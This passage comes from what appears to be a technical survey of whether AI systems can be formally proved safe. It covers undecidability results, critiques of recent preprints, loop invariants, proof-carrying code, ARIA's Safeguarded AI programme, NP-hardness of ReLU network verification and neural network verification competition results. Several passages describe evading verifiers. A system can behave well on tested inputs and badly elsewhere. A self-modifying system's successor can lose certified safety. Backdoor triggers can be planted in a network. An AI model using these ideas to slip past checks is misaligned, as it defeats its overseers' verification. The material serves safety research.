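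The added assumption does much less than the authors need. Take a program that runs any T on any I and then stops. It can simulate every Turing machine, and by step 4 it never harms anyone. If its output could do damage, we can add a last instruction that moves any number outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range. Then for every program α whatsoever,

```
[α ; y := min(1, max(0, y))] (0 ≤ y ≤ 1)
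```

is true over the real numbers, because the axiom for assignment turns the postcondition into 0 ≤ min(1, max(0, y)) ≤ 1, which holds for every y. The proof never looks inside α. So the ability to simulate anything does not put a system's safety beyond proof. The system must also make harm depend on how an arbitrary computation turns out, as HaltHarm does. (Most harms are of course harder to rule out than a number outside a range, but that is a difficulty about specifications.)

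In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk challenge the same assumption on design grounds. They argue that developers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved do not require such subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They reply that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, which can express every program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since programmers routinely write short, easily verified programs in Turing-complete languages. Even Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues for much the same conclusion as Alfonseca and colleagues,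 describes the undecidability result as holding "only for arbitrary programs".

Undecidability still constrains verifiers. A verifier that always halts and never passes an unsafe program must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, we could store those in a table, and the verifier and table together would decide safety for all programs, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the practical result as an error rate above zero, however small, in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But those errors can all be rejections of safe systems, because a verifier can reject every system it cannot prove safe.

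### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. One reply to the pessimists, from Melo and colleagues (2025), is therefore to restrict AI systems to finite machines that are sure to halt. Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that undecidability returns even with this restriction.

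A finite structure is a finite set of objects with specified relations among them, and it can describe a piece of hardware together with everything that happens on it. A first-order sentence is finitely valid if it is true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that the finitely valid sentences are not semi-decidable. The proof again uses halting. For any machine M, we can write a sentence φ_M that describes a complete halting run, with objects representing moments and positions on M's tape. It says that M begins in its starting state, that each moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M has halted at some moment. If M halts, its run provides a finite structure in which φ_M is true, and if M never halts, no such structure exists. So "not φ_M" is finitely valid exactly when M runs forever. Since no algorithm can confirm this for every machine that runs forever,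 none can confirm every finitely valid sentence.

Restricting attention to finite structures makes validity harder to prove. When infinite structures are included, every valid sentence has a proof in Gödel's system, so validity is Σ⁰₁, but no search is guaranteed to find every invalid sentence. Over finite structures alone, validity is Π⁰₁, because checking the structures in order of size eventually turns up a counterexample to any invalid sentence, but no proof system can prove every valid one.

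Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He grants that exhaustive search settles any one fixed configuration, though the search may be hopelessly long. This covers the ordinary case, because a trained network is deployed on a particular machine. The theorem also does not rule out a certificate for all sizes at once, since it concerns the class of all sentences, not each individual sentence. If a safety statement is valid in every structure, finite or infinite, it is true on every finite configuration and provable in Gödel's system.

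Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee must cover all configurations because a system able to modify itself might turn into any of them. His finite argument therefore depends on his argument about self-modification, the last one covered below.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, does not claim undecidability for most systems in use. The paper is also a preprint, written by an independent researcher, and states no venue. She grants that a language model with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. For such systems she argues for a "trilemma" in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, where fast means running in time at most polynomial in the size of the system.

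She gives two independent reasons for this. The first is that checking feed-forward ReLU networks is known to be NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The second is a "statistical barrier", which she says would remain even if P = NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of inputs, some misaligned system behaves exactly as an aligned one does on all of them.

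Her example is a family of systems with a single parameter θ. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval, which means θ ≤ 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, yet they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. Any n test inputs leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier has to reject all the aligned systems in the lower half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

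That is right for a verifier that can only run the system and look at its output. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and she measures the verifier's speed against the size of θ. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast, so her example refutes the theorem as she states it. For verifiers that read the weights, the trilemma for ReLU networks rests only on NP-completeness, so if P = NP, it disappears for the linear specifications covered by the NP-completeness result.

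Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly. He proves that a system can always evade a verifier that observes its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. He then claims that any verifier that finishes must work this way. The proof that 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 is a counterexample, since it covers every real input without running f on any of them.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU nodes to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. She then applied interval bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. For f with inputs from 0 to 1, the method bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 1) at 0, so f lies between 0 and 1 and the property is certified. With inputs from 0 to 2, it bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between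 0 and 1, which shows only that f lies between −1 and 2. The property still holds, but the method can't certify it because it treats the two nodes' ranges as independent, even though both nodes take the same x.

In Agarwal's experiment, the method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. She takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the result fits badly with that barrier because the method covers the infinitely many inputs in a box in a single pass, without sampling. It also isn't clear that completeness failed. The network reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may not have the property on the whole square, in which case declining to certify it was correct.

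### Complex inputs and outputs

Hasan (2026), in another preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for the obstacle in single episodes of behaviour. He encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one bit string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy on this input". The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string with no pattern has a complexity close to or above its own length.

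Hasan's theorem concerns a proof system whose proofs a machine can list and which proves only true statements. For large enough n, the system proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n", for any x. Suppose it proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then we could write a program that takes n, searches the proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form, and prints the x in that statement. Apart from a fixed part of length c, the program needs only the number n, which takes about log n bits. So K(x) is at most about c + log n, which is less than n when n is large. This contradicts the proved statement that K(x) > n.

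From this he concludes in the paper's abstract that, beyond a threshold of complexity, "true policy-compliant instances cannot be certified", which reads as a claim about all of them. His corollary makes the weaker claim that no verifier certifies every compliant instance above a given complexity.

The theorem establishes neither. It rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together, but only because K(x) > n is unprovable. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system of this kind cannot prove K(x) > n for any x once n is large enough, so it cannot prove any conjunction that includes K(x) > n either. Hasan's proof therefore works unchanged if P(x) is replaced with "x = x", which has a one-line proof for every x.

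A policy that requires the output to end in the bit 0 illustrates the failure. A fixed share of all strings complies, which is what Hasan assumes to show that complex compliant instances exist. The proof system can certify each of them, however complex, by checking its last bit. It cannot prove that they are complex, but certifying compliance does not require that. Some policies do have compliant instances with no proof, namely those whose set of compliant instances is not semi-decidable. That follows from the older argument about searching for proofs, which does not involve complexity.

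Even a sound version of the result would apply to one recorded output at a time, whereas a certificate for a network has to cover all its inputs. Hasan's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He proposes that each output carry its own proof of compliance, but if a compliant instance had no proof in the verifier's system, there would be no proof to attach.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

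A certificate applies to a fixed program, but a system that changes its own code or weights becomes a different program. Gumbau Mezquita models such changes with a computable function Φ that takes the text of any program x and returns the text of its successor, Φ(x). Let P be a property of the function that a program computes, and say that x and Φ(x) match on P if both have it or both lack it. He assumes that what Φ(x) computes depends only on what x computes. He also assumes that a program that never halts on any input lacks P and has a successor that lacks P, and that at least one program with P has a successor without it. Matching on P is then itself a property of the function that x computes, and some programs have this property while others lack it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

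He concludes that even if we know the present system has P, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will. Lasting certification is therefore possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he says such a system is no longer general.

This does not follow, as his own example shows. In that example, P is "halts on every input", and Φ turns x into a program that behaves like x on the input 0 and never halts on any other. No successor has P, so if we know that x has P, we also know that its successor does not. It is undecidable here whether x and its successor either both have P or both lack it, but only because it is hard to tell whether x has P, which the corollary assumes is already known.

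A different rule does give the kind of result he wants. Let P be the safety property "never outputs 2", and let the successor of a program x be Φ(x), the program "run x on the input 0 and, if it halts, output 2". For any machine M and input w, take the program "run M on w, then output 0". This program is safe because it can only output 0. Its successor outputs 2 exactly when M halts on w. So no algorithm can tell, for every program already known to be safe, whether the next version is safe. If a system may rewrite itself in any way, a certificate that the current version is safe gives no general way to tell whether the next one will be.

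Even so, a system can change and still keep its certificate. Consider a system whose version number t always outputs t + 3. Its behaviour changes at every step, yet a one-line proof shows that no version ever outputs 2. A more useful example is a rule that installs a new version only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof of its safety, and otherwise keeps the old version. If the first version is safe, every later version is too, because the rule preserves safety. The system can keep changing as long as it can find proofs, but it will have to forgo some harmless changes for lack of a proof.

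Gumbau Mezquita discusses such a scheme, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that nothing guarantees in general that re-certification will be correct. But the system is only at risk of failing to find a proof. If the proof system is sound and the checker works, any proof the checker accepts is enough. The same reply applies to his argument that an AI system supervising another must be at least as powerful as the system it audits, and so needs a supervisor in turn. A supervisor that only checks proofs has to check a finite list of lines, however powerful the system that produced them. It must stay out of that system's reach, because the invariant lasts only as long as no permitted change can alter the checker or the rule requiring its use.

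## The view that individual systems can still be proved safe

Defenders of certification can accept every undecidability theorem and still hold that individual systems can be proved safe, because a developer does not have to certify every program, or even every safe one. The developer needs a proof for only one chosen system, and can change the system if no proof turns up. The best logical support for this position comes from dynamic logic. A few simple rules are enough to prove any true statement of partial correctness over a suitable fixed domain, provided that the true first-order facts about that domain are available as axioms.

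### Proving a loop safe

The rules for sequence, choice and assignment took the network program N apart, but they never finish with a loop. For that one needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round preserves. If I → [α]I is true in every state, then so is I → [α*]I. Harel and colleagues derive from this the rule for while loops that Floyd–Hoare logic uses:

```
from       I and c  →  [α] I
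conclude   I  →  [while c do α] (I and not c)
```

Here c is the loop's test. If every round keeps I true, then I still holds when the loop stops, and the loop stops only when c is false.

Now put N inside a loop. Let s be a stored number. Each round gives the network 2s as its input and then moves s halfway towards the network's output y:

```
B  =  x := 2s ; N ; s := (s + y)/2
```

The claim is that if s starts between 0 and 1, it stays there after any number of rounds. The invariant I is 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

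1. The axiom for assignment turns [s := (s + y)/2]I into 0 ≤ (s + y)/2 ≤ 1.
2. That inequality holds whenever s and y both lie between 0 and 1.
3. N never changes s, and the earlier proof of [N](0 ≤ y ≤ 1) covers every input. So if I is true before N runs, both s and y lie between 0 and 1 afterwards.
4. The step x := 2s does not change s either. So I → [B]I is true in every state, and the loop rule gives I → [B*]I.

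This short proof covers infinitely many starting values and any number of rounds. It uses only one fact about the network, that its output lies between 0 and 1, so it also works for any larger network with that property.

The while rule also shows that if "while s < 0.9 do B" starts with s between 0 and 1 and stops, then s ends between 0.9 and 1. The loop stops after five rounds when s starts at 0.2, but runs forever when s starts at 0. The statement is still true in the second case because partial correctness applies only to runs that halt.

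Finding the invariant can be the hard part. Suppose that s starts at 0.2 and the bad state is s = 0.5. The condition "s is not 0.5" is true after every round, but it is not an invariant, because a round that began at s = 1/3 would end at 0.5. The proof needs a stronger condition, such as "s is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.45, or s is at least 0.675". Successive rounds take s from 0.2 to 0.3, then to 0.45, then to 0.675, and from there s never falls.

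### Relative completeness

Every true safety statement about a loop has a corresponding invariant. If φ → [α*]ψ is true over some domain, then the condition [α*]ψ is such an invariant, which we call I. It means that ψ holds now and after any number of further rounds.

1. φ → I is true, because it is the statement we assumed.
2. I → [α]I is true, because if ψ will hold after any number of further rounds, that is still so one round later.
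3. I → ψ is true, because the number of further rounds may be zero.

The remaining question is whether I can be expressed as a first-order formula. Harel and colleagues call a domain expressive for a programming language if, for every program α in the language and every first-order formula φ, [α]φ is equivalent over that domain to some first-order formula. Finite domains are expressive for most languages. So are arithmetical domains, which contain a copy of the whole numbers and operations that code finite sequences as single elements.

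Over an expressive domain, each of the three statements is about either the smaller program α or no program. Repeating the argument breaks the program down layer by layer until only first-order statements about the domain remain. A proof system that takes all the true statements of this kind as axioms therefore has a finite proof of every true partial correctness statement. This property is called relative completeness, and Stephen Cook proved it for Floyd–Hoare logic in 1978.

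Over arithmetical domains the result extends to all of dynamic logic, including termination, and Harel and colleagues call this arithmetical completeness. It needs one more rule, which counts down:

```
from       φ(n+1)  →  ⟨α⟩ φ(n)
conclude   φ(n)    →  ⟨α*⟩ φ(0)
```

If φ(n) is "x = n", the rule proves that the countdown loop reaches 0 from any whole number. The complete system for uninterpreted termination could not prove this, because the loop does not halt under every interpretation of its operations.

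### The facts that the proof takes for granted

None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, because no machine can list all the true first-order statements about the whole numbers. The incompleteness is now in the axioms about data rather than in the rules for programs. Someone who wants a certificate must still prove the statements it relies on from axioms that a machine can list, and some of those statements will have no such proof.

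For example, suppose a program Z goes through all finite lists of formulas in order, checks whether each is a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and outputs 2 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, Z never outputs 2. The invariant "no list checked so far proves 0 = 1" is easy to write, but showing that every round preserves it requires the fact that no list at all proves 0 = 1. This fact is the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Relative completeness assumes this fact. Set theory is stronger and does prove it, so anyone who accepts the axioms of set theory has a certificate for Z.

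Over a fixed finite domain, every true partial correctness statement has a proof that a machine can check completely. The machine can check any first-order statement about the domain by going through its elements, so none has to be assumed. The proof may be extremely long, but this result applies to any given program on a given computer, because the computer's memory is finite.

Networks are usually described over the real numbers, and the reals with addition, multiplication and order are not an expressive domain. For example, the loop "n := 0 ; while n ≠ r do n := n + 1" halts exactly when r is a whole number, but no first-order formula using these operations is true of exactly the whole numbers. To guarantee an invariant for every loop over the reals, one has to add the whole numbers to the language, which brings in undecidable facts about them. The proof for a particular loop may need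 none of these facts. The proof for B left only facts such as "if s and y lie between 0 and 1, so does (s + y)/2" to be checked, and Tarski found an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the reals with addition, multiplication and order.

### Designing systems so that a proof exists

Developers can use relative completeness to see where a proof could get stuck, and can try to avoid those places. Supporters of this approach respond to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify software in general, because designers can build their systems to be verifiable. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are among its best-known advocates, want AI systems to come with proofs, and want people and machines to refuse systems that don't.

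*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general scheme for guaranteeing that a system is safe, with three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where it simplifies, it should if possible allow too many outcomes rather than too few, so that a proof still holds if the world does only some of what the model allows.

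Ordinary software offers a precedent. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which engineers used formally verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers when running on real machines, including a manned helicopter. seL4 runs on general-purpose processors, and nobody could have certified it with a universal decision procedure. Its developers wrote it with the proof in mind. Ammann also concedes that the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

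Her document sets out the current plan of a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its proposals. In November 2025 the agency stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof.

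By May 2026 his successor, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists open rolling funding for cybersecurity alongside continuing research on certifying AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its next results will probably be proofs about ordinary code that AI systems write. These proofs could be very useful and still show little about whether anyone can certify the AI systems themselves.

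### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues also want safety to come from the architecture. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard, but they argue that developers can still build infinitely many aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They add that every model must reach a final state after finitely many steps.

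Safety is undecidable even for programs that always halt, as shown earlier by the program for g, whose output depends on whether another program has halted yet. That proof relies on g accepting every whole number as input. If a system always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs, an algorithm can decide whether it is safe by running it on each one. In practice, this can take too long. A system with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input pairs, and checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take more than 580 years.

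A system can also be safe without halting, as long as each round finishes. B* stays within its range however many rounds it runs, and a controller that steers a machine for years has no natural final state.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts on every input, so the developer has to use a language in which every program halts, for example one that fixes the number of rounds before each loop starts. Every such language leaves out some computable functions that are defined on every input. If a machine can list the language's programs for functions of one whole number as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, then the function that takes n to pₙ(n) + 1 is computable and always defined, but it differs from each pₙ at input n. This restriction doesn't exclude any feed-forward networks, since they contain no loops.

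The stock of proved operations is the more useful half of the proposal, though how useful it is depends on the property being proved. If two operations both keep numbers between 0 and 1, any chain of them does too, but the sum of their outputs can reach 2. Whoever designs the architecture therefore has to search again for an invariant, in this case a property that every permitted way of joining the parts preserves.

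### Code that carries its proof

A safety proof is of little use to the recipient of a program if they cannot tell whether the proof applies to that program. In proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a safety rule, and the supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's checker verifies the proof against the program before the program runs. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier, and tampering does no harm, because an altered program either fails the check or still obeys the rule. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, credits George Necula with coining the term almost three decades ago and extends the idea to programs that contain a neural network. She splits the proof into a statement about the network alone, a statement about the ordinary code around it, and a link between the two.

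In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give such a proof for a simulated car. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. A three-layer network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

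We can reconstruct why one fact about the network is enough to prove that the car stays on the road. Let p be the car's position, p₀ its position one step earlier, and c the network's output. The car repeats its last movement, p − p₀, adjusted by c and by the change in the wind, which shifts it by at most 1 metre in either direction. Its next position is therefore within 1 metre of 2p − p₀ + c. The network receives readings r and r₀ of p and p₀, with errors that make 2r − r₀ differ from 2p − p₀ by at most 0.75. Daggitt and colleagues require that 2r − r₀ + c lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road. The next position is then less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the middle, which is on the road. A car on the road produces a reading within 3.25 metres of the middle, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

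They proved this induction in Agda, a system that checks proofs written by people. To show that the network meets its requirement, they used Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples to statements about networks and reports when none exists. Neither tool is suited to both tasks. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified purely in a system like Agda has a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons. But solvers like Marabou cannot reason about the program around the network.

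The two parts also use different units. The network takes readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so Marabou searches for solutions to inequalities such as 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, which mean nothing to a road engineer. The Vehicle tool generates both versions from one specification in metres, so nobody has to check by eye that they match.

### Solvers that show their work

The car's proof depends on Marabou being right. Komendantskaya warns that even solvers designed to be exact have programming and rounding errors, which an attacker can exploit. A mature solver is also too large and complicated to verify directly. The solution is to have the solver produce evidence and to check that evidence instead of the solver.

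For example, to prove that the output y of the small network f never exceeds 1, a solver assumes y > 1 and looks for a contradiction. It splits the problem according to whether each ReLU is on or off. Two ReLUs give four branches, the same four cases that the choices in N produced. Within a branch every constraint is linear, and the Farkas lemma guarantees that if linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is false. In the branch with 0 ≤ x < 1, the output is x, so the constraints include x > 1 and 1 > x. Adding them with weight 1 each gives x + 1 > x + 1, which is false. The certificate consists of the tree of branches and the weights for each branch. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that each weighted sum is false.

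Komendantskaya reports that Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou. Their checker was written in C++, so doubts about rounding and programming errors remained. Desmartin and colleagues then rebuilt it in Imandra, a theorem prover that calculates exactly and can both run a program and prove things about it. This was the first checker for network verification that was itself proved correct. It offers a practical answer to Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers, because users no longer have to trust the solver, though they still have to place some trust in Imandra and the hardware.

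Each step is quick to check, but there may be very many of them. A network with n ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ branches, although solvers avoid most of them when they can show that a ReLU never switches over the inputs in question. A better certificate format is unlikely to remove the problem, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. If every safe network had a short certificate that was quick to check, then NP would equal coNP, meaning roughly that whenever "yes" answers to a class of questions have short proofs, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt this. So although every safe network has a certificate, some probably have only very long certificates of any kind.

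### What AI changes about the search

The proofs still have to be found, and people are automating that search. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports on a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The start-up had raised $2.2 million, which is a sign of interest but not evidence that the tool works. Ammann suggests a similar approach for networks that control physical systems. An AI system would train a second mathematical object, such as a function whose value provably falls at every step towards a stable state, and a small trusted checker would confirm that the object has the required properties. Mistakes by the AI would waste time but would not get an unsafe system approved.

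Dalrymple adds in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is a good training signal for AI models. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover all cases. If models trained this way get much better at finding invariants, certification will take less work, perhaps much less.

The theorems still apply when an AI system searches for the proofs, because that system is itself an algorithm. If it never certifies an unsafe program, it fails to certify some safe ones, whatever method it uses, even if it invents new axioms as it goes.

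No algorithm can compute, from a program's length, how long a search for a safety proof is worth continuing. If an algorithm could compute a limit on the length of the shortest safety proof for every provably safe program, then checking all proofs up to that limit would decide which programs are provably safe. No algorithm can decide this for proof systems strong enough to represent a program's steps.

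### The safe systems that get rejected

A policy of rejecting every program that lacks a safety proof will reject infinitely many safe programs, and pessimists can fairly ask whether these include the useful ones. A highly capable AI system might be safe for reasons that no one can turn into a proof. A developer who follows the policy would have to leave that system unused while a less careful competitor used it.

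For some properties the policy costs nothing, because the developer can wrap the system instead of rejecting it. Suppose that a program can test whether an output y is safe for an input x, and that a simple backup rule always gives a safe output. Then run

```
y := system(x) ; if safe(x, y) then do nothing else y := backup(x)
```

If the wrapped system halts, its output is safe. The proof needs only the fact that backup(x) is always safe. It doesn't depend on the original system's internals, so that system can be a network of any size. If the original system is safe, the backup is never used, and the wrapped version gives the same outputs but takes longer because of the test. So under these two conditions, every safe system has a version that gives the same outputs and can be proved safe, even if the original's safety has no proof. Ammann describes certified systems that use this pattern,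 with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

The dispute is then about how often both conditions hold. They are trivial to meet when safety only requires a number to stay within a range. For a car, the test has to predict where the car will be, which requires a model of the road and the wind, and the backup has to work from wherever the car is when the monitor activates it. For a system that gives medical advice or writes software for strangers, nobody has a test that determines whether a piece of text will lead to harm, and even refusing to answer is not always a safe backup.

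## The view that cost and specification set the limits in practice

People who hold a third view expect certification to fail for practical reasons rather than because of undecidability. A deployed network has finitely many nodes and runs on a finite machine, so an algorithm can always determine whether its outputs stay within given limits. But the algorithm may take far too long, and most of what people mean by "safe" has no precise definition for it to check.

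### Why checking a ReLU network is hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each joining three variables or negated variables. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

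The reachability problem for ReLU networks asks whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. If the output limits describe a bad state, a yes answer means that the network is unsafe. Any 3-SAT instance with n variables and m clauses can be turned into a reachability problem:

1. Give the network one input x for each variable, between 0 and 1. The value 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
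2. So far an input could also be 1/2. Two ReLUs compute |x − 1/2| as ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x). Between 0 and 1, the quantity |x − 1/2| − 1/2 is 0 at the two ends and negative everywhere else. Let the output z be the sum of these quantities over all variables. Then z = 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1.
3. For each clause, let a, b and c be the values of its three parts, which means x for a variable and 1 − x for a negated one. One more ReLU computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise.
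4. Let the output y be the sum of these values, which counts the true clauses.
5. Call an output bad if z = 0 and y = m. Some input leads to a bad output exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

For the clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", the input (1, 0, 0) gives z = 0 and y = 2, so this assignment satisfies both. The input (1, 1, 0) gives y = 1, because the second clause is false. Step 2 is essential because at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) the parts of every clause add up to 3/2, so y = m whatever the clauses are. Only the output z, which is −3/2 there, excludes that point.

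The network has 2n + m ReLUs in a single layer, and a program can write it down quickly. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, so reachability is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a list of which ReLUs are on and off leaves only linear constraints, and a fast algorithm can check whether those have a solution. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange. A network is safe when the answer to reachability is "no", so deciding safety is coNP-complete.

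The condition on two outputs is not what makes the problem hard. Wurm gives a different reduction that needs only an upper limit on one output, and his network turns out to consist of copies of the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). In terms of f, the clause "p or q or not r" becomes

```
f( f(2p − 1) + f(2q − 1) + f(1 − 2r) )
```

and the output adds up all the clauses. For any real p, f(2p − 1) is positive only if p is above 1/2, and f(1 − 2p) only if p is below 1/2. A clause can therefore have a positive value only if rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 makes it true. Since no clause contributes more than 1, the output reaches m if some assignment satisfies all the clauses and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. Proving "the output is at most m − 1 for every real input" is thus as hard as proving that a 3-SAT instance has no solution. This is the same kind of property as 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1, which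 took three cases for a single copy of f.

### Harder questions about the same networks

Like the arithmetical hierarchy, the polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how they alternate "there exists" and "for all", but the quantified objects must be short and the final test must be fast. Every problem in it is decidable. NP is its first "there exists" level and coNP its first "for all" level.

Wurm observes that the value of every node in a ReLU network can be described by a formula that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, and whose length is proportional to the size of the network. Sontag's 1985 theorem then places any property expressed this way no higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the level given by its quantifiers. Monotonicity, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output, can be stated with only "for all" quantifiers, and checking it is coNP-complete.

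Detecting backdoors is harder than verifying ordinary robustness. An attacker who supplies training data can plant a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, that makes the network misbehave. Whether there exists a trigger that works for all inputs is a "there exists" question followed by a "for all". Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the corresponding second level of the polynomial hierarchy when each entry of the trigger comes from a finite set of values. Unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level, no tool can detect backdoors with a polynomial number of queries to an ordinary robustness verifier.

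Uncertainty about the weights makes verification harder still. Suppose radiation or an attacker can alter the stored weights slightly, and we ask whether some alteration makes the network unsafe. The formula must then multiply variables, because both the weights and the node values are unknown. Wurm shows that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks with no ReLUs. Tarski's algorithm can still decide it, but this takes much more computation.

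Replacing real numbers with the finite precision of actual computers does not make verification easier either. Wurm cites Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who found verification PSPACE-complete when the network calculates with fixed-width numbers and the specification describes their bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. Restricting AI systems to finite machines, as Melo and colleagues propose, therefore removes undecidability but gives no reason to expect an answer in a reasonable time.

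### What verifiers manage

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on an annual contest in which teams run their verifiers on shared problems. Each problem pairs a network with a precondition and a postcondition. A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample or give up. The organisers allow at most six hours for each set of problems, so a single problem usually gets a minute or two on one rented machine. The limit per problem was 20 seconds for sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for the larger image classifiers and 116 seconds for the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues introduced.

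The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or about 95%. It bounds each node with linear formulas, which keep some of the dependence between nodes that plain ranges lose. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem. The total slightly overstates the tool's ability, because 1,080 of the problems involved networks with only about 4,000 parameters. All 124 of its failures were on image classifiers.

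| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
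| Image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

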